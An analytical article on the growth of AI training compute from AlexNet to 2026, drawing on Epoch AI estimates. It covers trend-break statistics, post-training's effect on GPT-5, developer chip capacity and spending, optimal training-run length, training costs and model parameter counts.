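Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute by a factor of at least 150. *Tracking large-scale AI models* described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰. The new figure may leave out compute for the simulated games, but the database's changelog has no entry for the revision. With the lower value, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time between the two is 5.8 months instead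 of 3.3.

Growth before 2017 is still fast after this revision because other large models remain. The same table puts GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 14,000 times AlexNet's compute four years earlier, or a doubling every 3.5 months. GNMT's figure is also uncertain. OpenAI reached nearly the same estimate by calculating the compute of a published training run and multiplying it by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, because the production version used far more data.

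The pause that Lyzhov noticed remains after the revision, but it now starts in 2016. In Epoch AI's table, only two models released before September 2019 used more compute than GNMT, and neither exceeded it by much more than 30%. Growth then resumed with several larger language models and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

### From AlexNet to Grok 4

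A simpler check uses only two models. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in September 2012, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5.0 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. Dividing gives growth by a factor of 1.06 billion over 12.8 years:

(1.06 × 10⁹)^(1 ÷ 12.8) ≈ 5.1× a year

That is almost exactly thirty doublings, or one every 5.1 months.

The figure for Grok 4 is weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their peak speed, above the usual 30–50%. Training partly in 8-bit would make the total easier to reach.

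Such errors have little effect on the growth rate because they are spread over nearly 13 years. If the true value were three times higher or lower, annual growth would be between 4.7× and 5.5×. Changing the endpoints has little effect either. Ending with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives 5.2× a year. Starting with a vision system from July 2012 that used slightly more compute than AlexNet, 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, gives 4.9×.

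Two endpoints give only an average growth rate. Dividing the same period at three other large models from Epoch AI's table gives rates that differ widely between intervals.

| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GNMT, September 2016 | 14,000× | 11× |
| GNMT, September 2016 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 47× | 2.9× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 68× | 4.5× |
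| GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 24× | 3.9× |

Multiplied together, these rates give the same billionfold increase, as would the rates along any other path from AlexNet to Grok 4, including one in which growth had stopped years ago. The individual rates in the table are not reliable trends, since each depends on only two models, both picked with hindsight because they were large. The calculation also gives no margin of error for the trend and doesn't cover typical models. It does confirm that training compute for the largest models grew roughly fivefold per year on average over the whole period.

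### The evidence for distinct eras

The shift to faster growth around 2010 is well supported. Sevilla and colleagues give non-overlapping 95% intervals for the doubling time of training compute, 17 to 29 months before the shift and 4 to 9 months after it. The exact date is less certain, because the data show no visible jump and AlexNet was not the first system of its kind. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on graphics chips by 2006, and some networks were about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. OpenAI put the shift in 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, partly because speech researchers had begun to turn to deep learning before AlexNet. The earlier trend is also estimated from only 19 models across nearly six decades.

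The evidence for a separate era of large-scale models from late 2015 is much weaker. The researchers picked out these models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. Any group chosen for its unusually high compute will lie above the rest, so the gap between the two trend lines doesn't show that the models form a distinct category. The slower growth of the large models is also uncertain, because the interval for their doubling time, 8 to 17 months, overlaps with the one for ordinary models. Lower thresholds, which let in more models, gave similar doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months. The researchers were not confident in the distinction, and in 2024 Epoch AI replaced the category with the top 10 models by compute.

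Epoch AI then tested whether the top 10's growth changed later. It compared a single exponential with a line that bends once and a line that bends and jumps. A more flexible line always fits past data at least as well, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that adds a penalty for each extra adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than ten usually counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring line.

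Without the two AlphaGo programs, the line with one bend scored 21 points better than the single exponential. It also scored better in all 1,000 datasets that Epoch AI generated by randomly resampling models from the original data. In the best fit, growth slowed at the start of 2018, though the bend could lie anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) used a different definition of the frontier and found a similar slowdown after about 2017, with a BIC difference of 32.

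The training compute of the largest models may have grown more slowly after 2018, or it may have fallen below the old trend once and then kept growing at nearly the same pace. The BIC does not clearly favor either explanation, since the line with a jump scored 203 and the line with only a bend scored 202. In the fit with a jump, compute grew 4.8× a year after the break, with an interval of 3.8× to 6.0×, which includes the 5.3× of the single exponential.

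Cross-validation, which fits a line to most of the data and measures its error on the models left out, gives less support to any break. The single exponential had an error of 0.53, the bent line 0.51 and the line with a jump 0.54, differences much smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. For Google DeepMind's models, the BIC also favoured a break but cross-validation did not, and Epoch AI kept the single exponential.

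The intervals may also be too narrow, because resampling treats models as independent even though some share most of their training. Epoch AI's table has separate entries for PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva, all at 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google built the last three by training PaLM further, so nearly all the compute in each entry comes from the same run.

For notable models as a whole, there is no good evidence that the growth rate has changed since 2010. The single exponential had the best BIC score, and the bent line scored better in only 42% of the resampled datasets. The interval for the bent line's growth rate after the bend ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year, because some resampled fits put the bend so late that only a few models came after it. Epoch AI could not rule out a gradual acceleration among these models.

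## Whether training compute has kept growing since 2024

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown 5× a year covers the whole period since 2020, but there is little evidence for the last two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that data after early 2025 are limited for closed models, whose developers keep the details private.

A trend line this long also responds slowly to recent changes. Suppose models are released at even intervals from January 2020 to October 2026, and their training compute grows 5× a year until mid-2025 and then stops growing. A line fitted to all of them still gives 4.3× a year, which is inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. If the models released after mid-2025 are missing because researchers can't estimate their compute, the line stays at 5×.

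### The largest models and the best ones

The models that perform best often use less compute than the largest ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. Threefold growth over that period is about 1.6× a year, while growth of 5× a year would have increased compute 56-fold.

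The figure for o3 is an estimate based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI presumes to be its base model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding at most 30% for post-training gives o3 up to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's total.

The largest training runs kept growing. xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not clearly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and also did not clearly beat other companies' best models.

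### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The exact figures for both models are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers the drop very likely and attributes it to a change in post-training.

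Around September 2024, developers found new methods for training reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. It also took far less additional compute, because post-training had until then used only about 1% as much as pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

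The saving explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute. OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that either plan would have taken too long or needed too many experiments. Reinforcement learning requires well-designed tasks and good data, which take time to build, and each experiment costs more on a larger model. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

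OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

Chips were scarce as well. Josh You, an analyst at the institute, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. In practice, such a run would probably have occupied about half the fleet for three months. The article also cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. Together, the run and inference would have left about 6% for experiments.

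Post-training cannot remain a small share of training compute if it keeps growing this fast. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. The table shows how much compute it takes to triple post-training at each stage, with pretraining compute set at 100 units.

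| Post-training compute | Total | Total after tripling post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 103 | 2% |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 18% |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 100% |

In the last row, a developer has to double the training budget to get the gain that came from raising it by 2% in the first. Epoch AI therefore expected the period of cheap gains to end within about a year, and training compute to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but said that obstacles such as shortages of good pretraining data and of tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent this.

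A less favourable explanation is that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. You believes OpenAI was disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Grok 4's results also support this explanation, although Lohn suggested to Transformer that xAI had relied on spending because better algorithms are harder to find. Neither model is a clean test of pretraining, because the companies differ in data and methods as well as compute. If scarce chips and cheap alternatives were the main cause, runs should have grown again once new data centres opened.

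### What is known about the largest runs of 2026

GPT-6 is the natural test of Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That score does not establish that the model used more compute than GPT-4.5. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In the first year after reasoning models appeared, most leading models still used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

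For run size, there is an informal outside estimate of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the likeliest example. It is an inference from the hardware that developers probably had, and it assumes:

- 300 MW of chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s
- a run of three months at 40% utilisation
- 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

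Multiplying these together gives just under 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware assumption is reasonable, since 300 MW was about a sixth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and about a fifth of Anthropic's. The other assumptions affect the result more. With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's total. With 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and twice as many chips, the result would be 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

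The estimate assumes a sparse model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters. By the 6-FLOP rule, that model would have to process about 170 trillion tokens, including repeats, which is more than ten times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

If the estimate is right, the compute used in the largest training run has grown 2.6-fold since Grok 4. That would be 3.6× a year if the growth took nine months, which is fairly close to the long-run trend, but only 2× a year if it took sixteen. The growth rate therefore depends on which 2026 model first used this much compute, as well as on the number format.

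In late 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. His minimum of 200,000 chips matches the number in the outside estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, 200,000 H100s would have been about half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 but only 11% a year later. OpenAI could therefore have spared the chips for a run of this size in 2026, which makes the outside estimate plausible but does not confirm it.

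An overview by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. This is weak evidence against larger runs in 2026, because the page is undated and parts of it are old. For example, it puts the largest known data centre at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's dashboard lists one with 1.5 million.

The number of large models will soon provide another test of whether training compute has kept growing. Epoch AI extrapolated from past releases that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first in its data was Grok-3, in February 2025. The count includes only models whose compute researchers can estimate, so a shortfall could be due to secrecy or slower growth.

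### Developers' computing capacity

AI developers' total computing capacity is better documented than their individual training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, which it measured in electrical power. That capacity grew from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW in late 2024 and 1.9 GW in late 2025.

To convert power into computing capacity, researchers need to know which chips OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the method:

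1. Take the power that OpenAI added each year.
2. Divide it among chip types in proportion to the power needs of the chips Nvidia sold, allowing up to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide each share by the power one chip needs, including its server and other equipment.
4. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts with its supporting equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt of GB200s is therefore equivalent to about 1,210 H100s.

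By this method, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is 17-fold growth in two years, or 4.1× a year. Power grew 9.5-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from chips that do more computation per watt.

The 90% interval for the last figure is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is whether OpenAI's disclosure covers only computing equipment or whole data centres, including their cooling. Epoch AI puts the chance that it covers whole data centres at 10%.

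As a check, Epoch AI also estimated capacity from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, much higher than the estimate from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 based on spending, compared with 4.5-fold based on power. The intervals are wide enough to allow for either growth rate.

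Estimates for two other developers are less certain.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |

Anthropic's growth rate is based on estimates from two different methods. The 2024 estimate comes from its cloud spending, while the 2025 estimate starts from a figure of 1.4 GW in a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's computing the lab uses. Its central estimate is a little under half in both years, but the range for 2024 runs from 25% to 76%.

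These figures end in December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW of power capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, somewhat slower than the 3× a year of the previous two years.

### Compute spending in 2026

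Spending figures are more recent. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, dated 18 November 2026, reports that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total.

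Spending and computing capacity can grow at different rates when prices change. Newer chips provide more computation per dollar, so capacity can grow faster than spending. But Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% during 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. Some of the growth in Anthropic's spending in 2026 therefore bought no extra computation.

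Much of the new spending also went to serving users. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew 1.6-fold in 2025, to about $8 billion, while its inference spending grew more than fourfold, to about the same amount. Its R&D computing capacity grew faster than its R&D compute spending, roughly tripling from an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 900,000 at the end of 2025. These estimates apply R&D's share of spending to the year-end fleets.

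### How much R&D compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Because developers train models months before releasing them, the estimate counts the final runs of models released between April 2024 and March 2025, which cost about $500 million in total.

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million, based on assumptions about the cluster, training time and chip prices. The share of R&D compute that goes to final runs can therefore change sharply from year to year, depending on whether a developer completes one very large run.

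OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute is also uncertain. The company reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion is only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research cost incurred in 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D compute spending at $5 billion. If the period was four years, the total was $7 billion and final training runs took about 7% of it.

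Developers behind the frontier might devote a larger share to final runs because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

OpenAI's compute kept growing even though its newest flagship, GPT-5, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. Experiments help to explain this. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

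Nobody can calculate the size of final training runs from R&D compute without a recent figure for the share those runs use. Suppose a developer's R&D compute triples in a year. If final runs stay at 10% of the total, their compute also triples. If their share falls to 5%, their compute grows only 1.5-fold, and if their share rises to 20%, it grows sixfold. The same growth in R&D compute could therefore accompany a sharp slowdown in the growth of training compute or growth faster than the long-run trend.

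### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on the question.

| Question | Measure | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| How far have developers scaled up a single model? | Largest training run | About 5× a year since 2020, with little direct evidence after mid-2025 |
| How much training does a leading model need? | Final run of the best model | At most about 1.6× a year for most leading models, March 2023 to September 2025 |
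| How much computation supports the search for better models? | R&D compute | Roughly 3× at OpenAI in 2025 |
| How much computation can a developer use for all purposes? | Total capacity | About 4× a year at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 |

Legal thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, apply to the training compute of a particular model, so company-wide totals can't be used instead. Capacity in H100-equivalents is also an imperfect guide to how many users a developer can serve, because inference depends on memory and connections between chips as well as peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

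Data-centre capacity indicates how large a training run could be. The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is nine times the total compute used to train Grok 4, but reaching it would require the company to give the whole site to one run and stop renting part of it to Anthropic.

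## More chips, longer runs and better hardware

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using chips with a higher peak speed, raising their utilisation or running them for longer. Training compute is the product of these four factors, so twice the chips and three times the running time give six times the compute. The table applies this to GPT-3 and Grok 4. It assumes that GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 200,000 chips for xAI's Colossus data centre, and the table assumes that Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours were spread over all of them.

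| | GPT-3 (2020) | Grok 4 (2025) | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20× | 1.8× |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit FLOP/s) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9× | 1.5× |
| Utilisation | 22% | 57% | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| Running time | 13 days | 51 days | 3.9× | 1.3× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600× | 4.2× |

The split between number of chips and training time is a guess, since half the chips running for twice as long would give the same total compute. Some of the apparent rise in utilisation may come from a switch to 8-bit numbers.

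### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Running time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

More chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added. Among the five largest models at each date, more chips account for 48%.

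The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, but the training compute of the same group of models grew 4.17× a year. Over seven years, that difference would compound to a factor of about 2.5. The gap arises mainly because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend comes from a different subset. When Epoch AI multiplied the three factors for each model with data on all three and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×.

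Rising utilisation could also have explained the gap. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew about 1.1× a year, but it had data for only 22 models, and the interval included no growth. When only models with complete data are counted, the gap closes without including utilisation.

### The largest clusters

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that operated between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. Among systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened, performance grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year.

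The fastest AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips. Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, was 57 times as fast as Summit. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

Growth of 2.5× a year is well below the growth in training compute, partly because the figure includes government machines, which grew more slowly than companies' systems, and measures every chip at 16-bit speed. For company systems measured in their fastest number format, Pilz and colleagues found growth of 3.0× a year. The length of training runs also grew by about 1.4× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.2× a year, which matches the trend in training compute.

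The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so a few missing clusters could change these rates. Growth has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation put the leading system at 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027, but Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million by November 2026.

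### Why very long runs lose

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth, but runs cannot keep getting longer forever. A developer that starts later can buy better chips and use better training methods, and at some point these advantages outweigh the lost time.

Five astronomers, including Gottbrath and Bailin, made an early version of this argument in 1999 in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A calculation that needs 41 months on today's computer then finishes about three months sooner if the researchers wait a year and buy a faster machine. Waiting saves time only for calculations that would otherwise take more than 26 months.

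Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to AI. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget must finish by time T and chooses a starting time S. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the compute per dollar by the deadline is proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Delaying the start by a day improves the hardware by a fraction g of a day's worth, and shortens the run by one day out of T − S. The gain and the loss balance when:

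T − S = 1/g

If only hardware improves, at a growth rate g of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years, much longer than any real run. Better training methods shorten the best length, because a developer usually has to keep the method it started with. In its later update, Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, while hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined growth is 4.05× a year, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

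The table applies these rates to a developer whose deadline is two years away. The last column shows how much useful training the same budget buys compared with starting immediately.

| Wait before starting | Length of run | Efficiency at the start | Useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1.0× | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.1× | 2.0 |
| 15.4 months | 8.6 months | 6.0× | 2.2 |
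| 18 months | 6 months | 8.2× | 2.0 |
| 21 months | 3 months | 11.6× | 1.4 |

A run of six months or a year gets within about 6% of the best result, so the limit on run length is soft. The best length also depends heavily on how fast training methods improve, which Epoch AI estimates at between 2× and 6× a year. It is 12 months at the low end of that range and under six months at the high end. Epoch AI's full interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

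The model also simplifies how developers behave. New chips arrive in generations, so waiting three months often brings no better hardware. A developer that rents chips could wait longer than the model suggests and then use many more of them for a short time. Bigger future budgets are another reason to wait, and including them cut the best run length to 6.5 months in the 2022 analysis. Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of the calculation that allows for this, which gives 10.2 months.

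### When runs stop getting longer

Training time for the five largest language models at each date has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. If that continues, Epoch AI expects runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. The trend implies runs of about seven months in late 2026. Little is known about how long the newest runs take. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was 90 to 165 days.

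If compute grows 5× a year and running time 1.4×, the computing speed devoted to the largest run grows 3.6× a year. Once runs stop lengthening, that speed would have to grow 5× a year to keep compute growing at the same rate. With chip speed still improving 1.4× a year and utilisation constant, the number of chips in the largest run would have to grow 3.6× a year instead of 2.6×. If the number of chips kept growing 2.6× a year, training compute would grow 46-fold in three years instead of 125-fold.

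Even if the largest data centre kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3× a year, that would fall short. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing even more slowly, at 2.5× a year, so the largest training run would take up a rising share of the world's new chips.

A developer could get more chips for one run by spreading it over several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. It could also use more of an existing cluster for the run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. That margin has probably shrunk, since Grok 4 would have occupied all of Colossus for 51 days.

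Building new clusters faster may be harder. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. This estimate covers a developer's total stock of chips, so training runs could still grow faster than the stock if they used a larger share of it.

### The cost of a training run

The cost of a run depends on whether it includes the full price of the chips. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost $40 million. The smaller figure, an amortised cost, counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The researchers assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, so a three-month run on new chips uses up about 8% of the purchase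 price.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. Those figures leave out staff, who accounted for 29–49% of the total development cost of the four models studied in detail.

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the cost estimates but gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5× a year. Epoch AI now puts cost growth at 3.5× a year. Its figures for individual models also suggest that costs have risen faster recently, by about 3× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

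The next table takes compute and cost from Epoch AI's list of large models and divides one by the other.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | $200,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

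Training compute grew 76,000-fold between GNMT and Grok 4. Spending grew 2,500-fold and compute per dollar grew 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the increase.

Some entries in the list are less reliable than these. FLAN 137B, a Google model from 2021, is listed at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $200,000, which would make its cost per FLOP a tenth of Grok 4's. The cost probably covers only the fine-tuning, while the compute includes the base model.

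### Cheaper hardware or bigger budgets

Chips have become more expensive as they have become faster, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly than speed. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast. It therefore delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold grew 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB300.

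The estimate uses peak speeds and the prices of the chips alone, so it leaves out the cost of servers and networking. It also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made, so these chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Switching to a shorter number format does not count as an improvement by itself, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation.

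If costs grow 3.5× a year and performance per dollar improves 1.49×, training compute should grow 5.2× a year, which is close to the measured 5×. The match is only approximate, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. By this calculation, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, compared with 61% using the older rates of 2.4× for cost and 4.2× for compute.

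Clusters show a similar pattern. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9× a year, reaching $7 billion for Colossus, while their performance grew 2.5× a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance.

With a fixed budget, a 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar would have raised training compute about sevenfold in five years. Growth of 5× a year raises it about 3,000-fold over the same period.

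## Model complexity and algorithmic efficiency

Discussions of AI scaling often list growing "algorithmic complexity" alongside faster chips and bigger budgets. The phrase can refer to a model's number of parameters, the operations it performs per token, the intricacy of its training procedure, or complexity as computer science formally defines it. Researchers can count parameters and operations, but they have no standard unit for the intricacy of a training procedure, and formal complexity analysis does not work for a whole model.

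### Parameters and operations per token

In machine learning, "complexity" often means size. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the word this way when comparing two image classifiers. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, labeled 58% of images correctly, and VGG16, with 138 million parameters, labeled 71% correctly.

Language models later grew far larger. In the table, operations per token are those of the forward pass.

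| Model | Parameters | Operations per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 213 million | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 7.5 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large (sparse) | 400 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

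The number of parameters grew about 820-fold in the three years between the original Transformer and GPT-3, or roughly tenfold a year. Over the next four years, up to Llama 3.1-405B, it grew only 2.3-fold, while the number of training tokens grew 52-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in parameters therefore accounts for about 17% of the growth in training compute between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. These models were hand-picked and are too few to establish a trend, and the series is hard to extend because developers such as OpenAI no longer disclose the size of their largest models.

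Sparse models can have more parameters without a proportional increase in compute. A small routing network scores their blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. Trinity Large has almost as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B and was trained on slightly more tokens, but its training took about a thirtieth of the compute.

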